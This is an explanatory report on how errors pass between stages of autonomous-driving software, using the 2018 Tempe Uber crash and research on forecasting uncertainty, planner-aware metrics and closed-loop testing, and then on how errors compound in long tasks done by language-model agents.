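In the fatal crash in Tempe in March 2018, the sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the later stages misused what they received. A woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, approached at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what its software did. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes two rules that largely determined the forecasts:

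- The software gave each object a goal based on its class. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary.
- When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
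| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected her and estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary | Lidar detected her for the first time, so it had no history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The class changed and the history was lost |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | The class stayed the same, so some history was available |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Left lane or stationary, alternating | Each change of class removed the history again |
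| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | The class changed and the history was lost |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | Some history was available |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The history was lost, and the car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her was no longer possible, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
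| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The operator took the wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing the road, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary while she walked steadily towards the car's lane.

Keeping the history might not have been enough, because the class also determined the goal. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had only about 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of history, respectively, and still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The right class would not have fully solved the problem either. The design did not account for jaywalking and assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although the software could have predicted her path from her observed movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

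Uber added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. An emergency was any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 m/s³. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay and still could not avoid a collision within those limits afterwards. In that case, Uber had designed the software to sound an alarm and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

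A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the delay mattered less than the limit on jerk. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had started braking as hard as its limits allowed 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. With the same maximum braking but the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. By then, the software had already spent 4.4 of the available 5.6 seconds without detecting that a collision was likely.

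The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies her failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works) as contributing factors, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian, who was impaired, crossed away from a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing.

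The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. There was also little sign of the problem in the fleet's record. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, an Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two.

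Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed. It also removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software correctly classified the pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. That version also included other changes, so the simulation cannot show how much any one change helped.

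### Passing on the uncertainty

In Tempe, the repeated changes of class were a sign that the classification was unreliable, but the system predicted the path from one class at a time as if it were certain. Prediction systems often treat estimated positions and speeds as certain too. Many trackers calculate a covariance matrix, which describes the likely size of the errors in an estimate and how they are related. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, explain that most forecasters ignore this matrix and use only the most likely value.

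Suppose a tracker estimates that a pedestrian is 4 metres from a car's lane and walking towards it at 1 metre per second. The standard error is 0.2 metres for her position and 0.3 metres per second for her speed. If she keeps walking, the best estimate puts her 1 metre short of the lane after three seconds. A forecaster that treats these inputs as exact and allows 0.3 metres for its own error gives her a 0.04% chance of being in the lane by then. If it includes the tracker's uncertainty, the standard error becomes

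√(0.2² + (3 × 0.3)² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.97 metres

and the chance rises to about 15%. The best estimate is the same in both cases, but a planner should respond to them very differently.

Ivanovic and colleagues made two changes to Trajectron++, an established forecaster that predicts a probability distribution over future positions. They gave it the tracker's covariance as an extra input, and they added a term to the training objective. Leaving out terms that the original model already had, training tries to maximise

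log p(y) − D(p, N(y, Σ))

Here p is the predicted distribution, y is the recorded future position, and N(y, Σ) is a bell-shaped distribution centered on that position with the tracker's covariance Σ. D is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The first term alone encourages overconfidence because it is highest when all the predicted probability is at the recorded position. Supplying the covariance without the second term therefore did not change the spread of the forecasts.

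The method was tested on driving data from Boston and Singapore, using a real detector and tracker. If a two-dimensional forecast states its uncertainty correctly, about 86% of true positions should fall within two standard deviations. At three seconds, about 15% did for Trajectron++ and 55% for the new method. The average error in final position was 3.66 metres for Trajectron++ and 3.09 metres for the new method. With tracks made from human labels, Trajectron++ had an error of only 2.34 metres, though the two tests may not have covered exactly the same vehicles. The new method was much less overconfident, but a planner that trusted its stated uncertainty would still leave too little room around other vehicles.

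Their covariance describes errors in an object's position and motion, but sometimes the tracker is unsure which detection belongs to the object. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, combine both kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = average variance of each candidate detection + variance between the candidates' positions

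If two equally likely detections are 2 metres apart, the second term is 1 square metre, so the standard error along the line between them is at least 1 metre, even if each detection is precise.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues tested three pedestrian forecasters on video with real tracking errors. On footage of a street in Oxford, their full method reduced the average error of one forecaster, VISTA, from 1.57 to 0.56 metres, counting only the best of 20 forecasts each time. Most of that gain came from training on artificially noisy tracks, which by itself reduced the error to 0.64 metres. In a separate comparison that used noisy training throughout, representing uncertainty in the inputs and outputs reduced VISTA's error from 0.72 to 0.64 metres. The method does not repair completed identity switches, and the researchers did not test it on driving.

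Uncertainty about an object's class is closer to the problem in Tempe. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared Trajectron++ with HAICU, a similar forecaster that also uses the probability of each class. They connected both to a planner that keeps the car out of a region around each predicted vehicle. The region grows with the forecast's uncertainty, so an overconfident forecast leaves too small a margin, and an underconfident one can slow the car unnecessarily.

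In closed-loop simulation with eight-second forecasts, HAICU had a driving score of 0.79, against 0.55 for Trajectron++, even though HAICU's position errors were larger (an average of 5.70 metres against 4.71). But a baseline that assumed every vehicle would keep its current velocity scored 0.72, and with standard errors of 0.04 on both its score and HAICU's, HAICU's lead over it was not clear. The experiment shows that HAICU's forecasts suited this planner better than Trajectron++'s, but it does not directly show the benefit of passing on uncertain classes, because the simulated scenes contained no information about class uncertainty.

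### Measuring how errors pass between stages

When a late stage makes an error, the logs rarely show whether it came from that stage or an earlier one. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, separate the two statistically. They model the rate of errors in a component at time t as

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α exp(−β(t − tⱼ))

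The constant λ₀ is the rate of errors that start in the component itself. The sum covers earlier errors in the previous stage, which occurred at times tⱼ. Each raises the rate by α at first, and the effect fades at a speed set by β. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the probability that each error came from upstream and updating λ₀, α and β. It ignores links between errors in different time windows, which saves a lot of computing time. If the windows are too short, it misses real links and underestimates how much errors spread.

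In artificial data with known answers, two detectors each made 0.2 errors per unit of time, and each error caused an average of 0.3 errors in the next component. That component also made 0.5 errors of its own per unit of time, so its total rate was 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. About 19% of its errors came from the detectors, but an engineer who ignored the detectors would attribute every error to the component itself.

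Pan and colleagues then injected errors into camera and lidar detection in a driving simulator and recorded the resulting errors in locating objects. The injection rates imitated weather, from zero in clear conditions to 60% for both detectors in fog. They ran each scenario 30 times for 200 seconds, fitted the new model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. The new model did about as well as standard reliability models when the bad weather was constant and clearly better when it was intermittent. The standard models use no information from earlier stages, which makes sudden bursts of errors hard to predict. The study did not measure how often errors in locating objects reach the planner or cause a crash.

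In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) built a model of crashes in which a car moves between eight states. Each state specifies whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 metres per second, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. In each hazardous state, perception can miss the hazard for a while, or the driving policy, which here includes any safety monitor, can respond wrongly. They had to assume many of the failure rates.

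The table gives the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours, or about half a million kilometres at 60 km/h.

| Assumed failures | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000; policy perfect if it detects the hazard at once | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perception perfect; policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | just over 2% |
| Perception overlooks 1 in 10,000; policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.8% | 3% |
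| Perception overlooks 1 in 10,000; policy failure rate of 10⁻⁶ | 0.6% | 1% |

At high speed, perception failures between intersections added more risk than those at intersections, while at low speed the reverse was true.

Popov and colleagues conclude that the policy's failure rate after timely detection matters most. In their final runs, raising the policy's failure rate after late detection by up to 100 times made almost no difference, because perception and the policy both had to fail on the same hazard. This result depends heavily on the assumption that perception rarely fails. They describe even one missed hazard in 1,000 as probably very optimistic, yet the final runs assumed at most one in 10,000. The runs with the less reliable policy also had worse perception, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two. The Tempe crash is hard to classify as either timely or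 late detection, because the sensors found the pedestrian early but the software did not treat her as a hazard until 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Removing the interfaces

End-to-end driving replaces the chain of separate programs with a network that learns to turn sensor data into a driving plan. Engineers train the stages together, so the network can learn to keep any detail that improves the plan, such as which way a pedestrian is leaning. A modular system would discard that detail if the interface had no place for it. An end-to-end network also doesn't have to choose a single class for an object before predicting its path, which would avoid the rule that erased the pedestrian's history in Tempe.

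Many end-to-end systems still have stages. *UncAD* (2025) describes most end-to-end systems as having perception, prediction and planning parts that exchange learned features. These systems typically build a map without measuring its uncertainty, so information can still be lost inside the network. UncAD estimates that uncertainty and passes it to prediction and planning, much as Ivanovic and colleagues did with tracks. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places three well-known end-to-end systems, TransFuser, UniAD and LAV, close to a hybrid category because their training includes separate targets for intermediate tasks.

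*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports that by 2024–2025, end-to-end networks trained on data from large fleets had begun to surpass modular systems in performance and passenger comfort, and describes carmakers such as Rivian and Mercedes-Benz adopting the approach. But a more comfortable ride isn't evidence of a safer one, and larger datasets may explain part of the improvement. A fair test would require training both designs on the same data and driving them on the same routes. Joint training also doesn't guarantee good driving, as UniAD's poor closed-loop score shows.

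The main drawback of end-to-end networks is that errors are harder to trace. Ivanovic and colleagues note that end-to-end forecasters handle uncertainty only implicitly, which makes it difficult to test what would have happened with a different input. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because the software had recorded a class and a predicted path at each moment. If a network had no such outputs, investigators would have the sensor data and the car's movements, but much less evidence of why the car failed to brake. Uber could also rewrite the rule that discarded the tracking history. With an end-to-end network, engineers would probably have to retrain it and then check that the new version was not worse at something else. Hybrid systems that also report objects and forecasts give investigators and runtime monitors more evidence, but the plan may not depend on those reports.

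## Which prediction errors change how a car drives

Many errors in a car's forecasts have no effect on its driving. If the software wrongly predicts that a van far behind will change lanes, the car's driving doesn't change. A much smaller error about a pedestrian at the kerb can cause a crash. The usual accuracy scores penalise the error about the van more heavily, so researchers have looked for ways to weight each error by its effect on the car's plan.

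### Two forecasts with the same score

Besides average displacement error (ADE), benchmarks usually report final displacement error (FDE), the distance between the predicted and recorded positions at the last step. For a forecast ŷ of a path y over T steps,

ADE = (|ŷ₁ − y₁| + … + |ŷ_T − y_T|)/T and FDE = |ŷ_T − y_T|

Most forecasters predict several possible paths, and benchmarks often score only the most accurate of six. A forecaster can therefore get full credit for a path even if it gave that path the lowest probability.

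Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 33 metres from the point where a pedestrian is about to cross. She is 2 metres from the car's path and walking towards it at 1 metre per second. One forecast puts her speed at 1.5 metres per second and another at 0.5. The table shows her distance from the edge of the path, which is negative once she has crossed it.

| | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | ADE | FDE |
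|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1.0 m | 0 m | −1.0 m | | |
| Forecast too fast | 0.5 m | −1.0 m | −2.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| Forecast too slow | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |

The planner brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as a forecast puts her in the car's path within three seconds. With the fast forecast, the car brakes at once and stops about 14 metres short of her. With the slow forecast, it keeps going for another second. By then she is 1 metre from the path, and even a forecast at half her real speed has her entering it, so the car brakes. It needs almost 19 metres to stop but has only 18, so it is still moving at 3 m/s when it reaches her.

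### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score for object detectors called planning KL-divergence, or PKL. They trained a neural network to predict where a human driver would go, given a map and the surrounding objects. To score a detector, they run the network on the true objects and again on the detected ones, then compare the two sets of predicted positions for the car:

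PKL = sum over the next few seconds of D(positions given true objects ‖ positions given detected objects)

D is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Missing a fast car nearby raises PKL more than missing a slow or distant one, although nobody programmed that rule. The standard score for the nuScenes driving dataset hardly changes in the same test. In a survey about scenes where the two scores disagreed, 79% of 730 responses agreed with PKL about which errors were more dangerous, though some comments suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task.

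PKL requires labelled objects and a trained planner, and it measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm results. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives an example in which a harmless error changes a car's movement more than a harmful one does. One car makes a wide detour around a cone that isn't there, while another makes only a slight detour and hits a real cone.

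Li and Yang look instead at the values a planner gives its options. In their simplest case, a car 2 metres wide can drive straight on or brake hard. Driving on carries a penalty of 10 if a cone is in the car's path and none otherwise, while braking always carries a penalty of 5. The cone is really 2 to 3 metres to the left of the car's centre line, so driving on is better by 5. If the software places the cone 0 to 1 metre to the left, an error of 2 metres, braking appears better by 5. If it places the cone 2 to 3 metres to the right, the error is 5 metres, but driving on still appears better by 5.

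The general formula for the change in preference between the best action a* and an alternative a is

∫ (q(s) − p(s)) × (U(s, a*) − U(s, a)) ds

Here p(s) is the true probability distribution over states of the world, q(s) is the one the perception software reports, and U is the value the planner gives to an action in a state. Li and Yang split the perception error, q − p, into a planning-critical part, which changes this integral, and a planning-invariant part, which leaves it at zero. The 5-metre error is entirely planning-invariant. Measured by squared size, one-third of the 2-metre error is planning-critical. The overall score is the largest drop in the planner's preference for a* over any alternative it considered.

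This can rank errors very differently from PKL. Li and Yang simulated a car travelling at 14 metres per second, with braking limited for comfort, so it needed about 30 metres to stop. By PKL, a missed obstacle was worse the closer it was. By Li and Yang's score, the worst miss was at 30 metres, because the car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even if it had detected it. That ranking depends on the planner's values. Detecting the nearer obstacle would still have let the car slow down before impact, and a planner that gave enough weight to a softer impact would probably rank the errors differently. The method also requires access to those values and to the plans the planner rejected.

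Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, estimate how prediction errors affect planning without running a planner. They fit a cost function to recorded human driving, with terms for staying in the lane, steering and braking gently, and keeping away from others. They then calculate how much the function's value changes when another road user's predicted position moves slightly, and use this planning sensitivity to weight ADE or any other error measure. In a simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts had the same ADE and FDE, but the sensitivity was 0.90 for the one that veered into the car's path and 0.21 for the one that veered away.

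The sensitivity describes only small changes around one predicted position, so it can miss the effect of a large error. In the head-on example, an error gets extra weight only if the sensitivity is higher for the forecast than for the true path, where it was 0.57. So a forecast that wrongly places another car out of the way gets no extra weight, although this kind of error makes a car brake too late.

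All these methods estimate an error's effect from the scene in which it occurs. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, wait until the drive is over and compare what the car did with what it should have done, given how everyone else actually moved:

regret = highest P(action | others' real movements) − P(action taken | others' real movements)

P is the probability that the planner would choose an action if it had known those movements. Regret is high when a wrong forecast led the planner to a choice it would have been unlikely to make with hindsight. A simpler version subtracts rewards instead of probabilities, but rewards are hard to compare between scenes. The reward version gave 11.4 to a collision with a stopped truck and 11.7 to an aggressive swerve at a junction, whereas the probability version gave 0.56 and 0.34.

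Nakamura and colleagues applied this to 96 simulated drives. The 20 with the highest regret had only a 35% overlap with the 20 with the highest ADE. Retraining the forecaster on 20 high-regret drives reduced the collision penalty in new high-regret scenes from 10.8 to 3.8. Retraining on 20 random drives reduced it to 7.2, and using all 76 available drives reduced it to 1.2. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only three new high-regret scenes. Measuring regret also requires accurate logs, because a tracking error can make a good decision look bad. The method assumes that other road users would have moved in the same way if the car had acted differently.

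### Do more accurate forecasts improve driving?

The top 20 entries on the leaderboard for Waymo's forecasting dataset are within 8 centimetres of each other. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested whether such small gains improve driving in *Closing the Loop*. They trained three forecasters (MTR, Wayformer and Autobot) on four collections of recorded traffic (nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo Open and Shifts). They also trained a smaller version of each, and included both simple extrapolation from current motion and perfect forecasts taken from the recording.

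Each forecaster supplied predictions to two planners. The single-path planner, MPCC, uses only the most likely path for each road user. The branching planner, RBMPCC, prepares several plans for different possible paths. These plans start the same way, so the car can delay choosing between them until the situation is clearer.

The tests used 50 interactive 15-second scenes, including merges, lane changes and pedestrian crossings, from a fifth collection, nuPlan. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and is zero for any scene in which the car is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area. The errors in the table are the ADE of the best of six forecasts during these scenes.

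| Forecaster | Parameters (millions) | Error | Single-path score | Single-path collisions | Branching score | Branching collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | – | 0 m | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.88 m | 0.693 | 10% | 0.836 | 4% |
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
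| Autobot | 1.5 | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| Autobot-Mini | 0.74 | 1.18 m | 0.580 | 14% | 0.805 | 4% |
| Extrapolation | – | 2.93 m (one path), 1.52 m (six paths) | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

More accurate forecasts only partly translated into better driving. With the branching planner, perfect forecasts gave the best driving and extrapolation the worst, but the forecasters in between did not rank in order of their prediction error. Driving stayed robust until the average error exceeded about 1.3 metres. With the single-path planner, extrapolation scored as well as any trained forecaster. Switching from the single-path planner to the branching one raised the score for every forecaster. Even with perfect forecasts, the single-path planner collided in six of the 50 scenes.

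MTR-Mini scored higher than the full MTR when each was used with the branching planner, despite having 86% fewer parameters. The test had only 50 scenes, so collision rates of 2% and 8% mean one collision and four, which is too small a difference to establish that the smaller model is better. The result does suggest that MTR's 4-centimetre advantage in accuracy had little value.

Displacement error also doesn't measure whether forecasts are stable over time, because benchmarks require only one forecast per scene. Autobot's forecasts changed about twice as much from one moment to the next as MTR's. The single-path planner had to keep replanning in response, which may explain its poor scores with Autobot. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that driving performance also depends on the trade-off between a forecaster's accuracy and its computing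 speed.

There is also good evidence that open-loop error can predict how well a car drives. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) trained one simple design with increasing computing power, and closed-loop failures fell steadily along with open-loop error. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar pattern when it increased the training data for imitation and reinforcement-learning models, though the gains for imitation levelled off at around 20,000 scenes. These results are compatible with those of Bouzidi and colleagues. Scaling up one design can greatly reduce its error while leaving much else the same, whereas rival designs may differ by a few centimetres in error and by much more in stability, speed and how well they suit the planner.

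Closed-loop scores also need careful reading because they depend on more than safety. Across the eight systems Wang and colleagues compared, the closed-loop score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with a measure of progress along the route but only 0.45 with a measure of collision avoidance. All eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collision avoidance, which left little variation to correlate. A system called SafeDrive scored highest for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly.

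### From detector to planner

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test one stage earlier by passing the output of object detectors to two planners: PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, and Diffusion Planner, which learned from recorded driving. They tested three camera-based detectors, each as released and after corrections for the test vehicle's cameras and frame rate. Each simulated drive lasted 16 seconds, with a new plan every half second. A drive succeeded if the car avoided at-fault collisions, stayed on the road, obeyed the traffic rules and didn't stop without a reason. Precision in the table is mean average precision for vehicles, a detection score from 0 to 1.

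| Objects given to the planner | Precision | PDM-Closed success | Diffusion Planner success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| Position-embedding detector, released | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| Position-embedding detector, corrected | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Anchor-sampling detector, released | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Anchor-sampling detector, corrected | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
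| Driving-stack detector, released | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Driving-stack detector, corrected | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |

Detection errors hurt PDM-Closed. Its at-fault collision rate was 6.9% with true objects and at least 12.7% with detected ones. Large gains in precision helped, but its best result with detected objects came from the least precise of the three corrected detectors. Diffusion Planner did slightly better with four of the six sets of detected objects than with the true ones, so its main limit was probably its own planning. The drives overlapped because they started one second apart, so differences of a few percentage points are hard to interpret.

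Zhu and colleagues also found that training a planner to raise its open-loop score can make it drive worse. They ran a separate test on 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the released planner had failed on them in open loop. The extra training raised the open-loop score from 0.784 to 0.809, but closed-loop success fell from 84.4% to 78.1% and collisions rose from 7.8% to 12.2%.

The cause was a small error at the start of each plan. The training reward covered the whole plan, but the car carried out only about the first half second before planning again. After training, each plan began about 0.7 metres per second faster than the car was going. This kind of error barely affected the reward; speeding up the start of recorded human drives by 1 metre per second changed it by less than 0.001. Each new plan added the extra speed again, so the error compounded. When the researchers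 rewarded the result of repeated planning and kept the start of each plan close to human driving, success rose to 95.2%, with an open-loop score of only 0.785.

### One planner, and traffic that does not react

Ivanovic and Pavone object that a score like PKL depends on one planner. If the score gets worse, engineers can't tell whether the detector or the planner is responsible, and a detector may do well only because its output suits that planner. Extrapolation tied for the best score among imperfect forecasters with one planner and came last with the other, which supports the objection.

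Li and Yang reply that this dependence is not necessarily a drawback, as long as engineers validate the planner first and compare only scores from the same planner. Their reply is convincing for a company developing a single car, because its detector's errors affect the driving only through its own planner. It is less convincing for a public leaderboard, where the choice of planner could decide the winner. Testing with two very different planners, as Bouzidi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues did, at least shows the dependence. Ivanovic and Pavone's cost function removes the need for a particular planner, but its results still depend on which terms the researchers include.

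Both sets of tests are also limited because the other road users in the simulation repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. If the car brakes early, the driver behind doesn't slow down, and if it pushes into a gap, nobody makes room. PKL also assumes that others do not react to the car. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, points out that a car's plan changes what others are likely to do, and that systems which ignore this tend to drive too cautiously.

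Philion and colleagues defend the assumption for short horizons, where it isolates how well the car can anticipate events from what it has already detected. Bouzidi and colleagues add that keeping traffic identical in every run makes it easier to attribute differences in results to the forecaster. These are good reasons to compare components using recorded traffic, but the resulting collision rates are a poor guide to how often a car would crash on a real road.

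The weak link between displacement error and driving does not depend on this assumption. In the closed-loop benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, other road users react to the car, and displacement error still did not predict the driving score. However, a program determines those reactions, and real drivers may respond differently.

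## How errors build up in long tasks done by language-model agents

A car gets fresh sensor readings many times a second, and they soon correct most of its forecasts. A language-model agent works largely from a record of its own earlier steps, so a mistake can stay in that record for hours. The simplest estimate of how long an agent can work without failing assumes that it gets each step right with the same probability p and that a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ, and the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time, its 50% horizon, is

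ln 0.5 / ln p

An agent with a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 has a horizon of 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 has a horizon of 693. A test of single steps would show a difference of less than one percentage point between them, although the second agent can do tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that short tests can make progress in AI look slower than it is.

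### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same formula in a 2023 debate at New York University. He wrote on one of his slides that autoregressive language models are "doomed". These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each on the ones before it. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers would be correct.

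The argument assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, regardless of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects itself. The first assumption is a simplification that experiments contradict. The flaw in the second weakens LeCun's conclusion more, because a model can write that its last line was wrong and then redo it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of those mistakes before they do harm. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, so its horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. The agent teams in *MASIF* corrected or worked around only about 35% of their identified errors. At that repair rate, the horizon would be 106 steps.

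The formula works better for tasks in which errors can't be repaired. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length fingerprint. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. One wrong digit would make the answer wrong. A model with p = 0.99 would succeed about 14% of the time, but gpt-oss-120b was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, which implies a p of about 0.9975.

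Those 34 runs exclude 71 that never produced an answer, some of them development runs that the researchers aborted. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate falls to 20%, much closer to the 14%. Nearly half of the 71 stopped within the first 24 calls, which is more early failures than a constant error rate would produce. Pai and Xian link many of these early stops to the software that served the model. When that software did not pass the model's own reasoning back to the model at each turn, the success rate collapsed.

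### Models that see their own errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Of the seven open models tested, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of still being right after 15 turns when it answered without writing out any reasoning. If its accuracy were constant, it would have to make errors on more than 4% of turns, which does not fit a nearly perfect start.

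Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, possibly because the record of the conversation was getting longer, because it contained more of the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

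With an error-free record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the record contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record, but past errors still made them less accurate. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

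Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and are trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct results, largely avoided the problem. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. The training may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. It may also help that the software removes the working for earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The second explanation has some support, because the models' working did not refer back to earlier answers and removing old turns from the record also helped models without reasoning. Neither asking a model to check its answers nor asking an ordinary model to think step by step fully solved the problem.

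It is less clear that reasoning protects an agent on a real job. An agent that repairs a program can't start fresh at each step, because it has to work with the files it has already changed. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on more realistic tests, including online shopping and household tasks in a text-based simulator.

In another test, the model received all the words at once and had to return only the total. Large models that answered without reasoning could not handle more than about six words. Reasoning models from 2025 kept at least 80% accuracy on much longer lists: 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the pᵗ formula, GPT-5's result requires an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that autoregressive models cannot sustain long chains of correct steps, although adding numbers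 is a fairly easy test of sustained work because a model can add them in any order or in groups.

### Half-lives

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures task length in human working time because real tasks do not divide neatly into equal steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, had models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve of success against human time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The researchers attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The pᵗ model does not account for this ability to adapt.

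Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of these curves, in which the hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far) is constant throughout a task. If so, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

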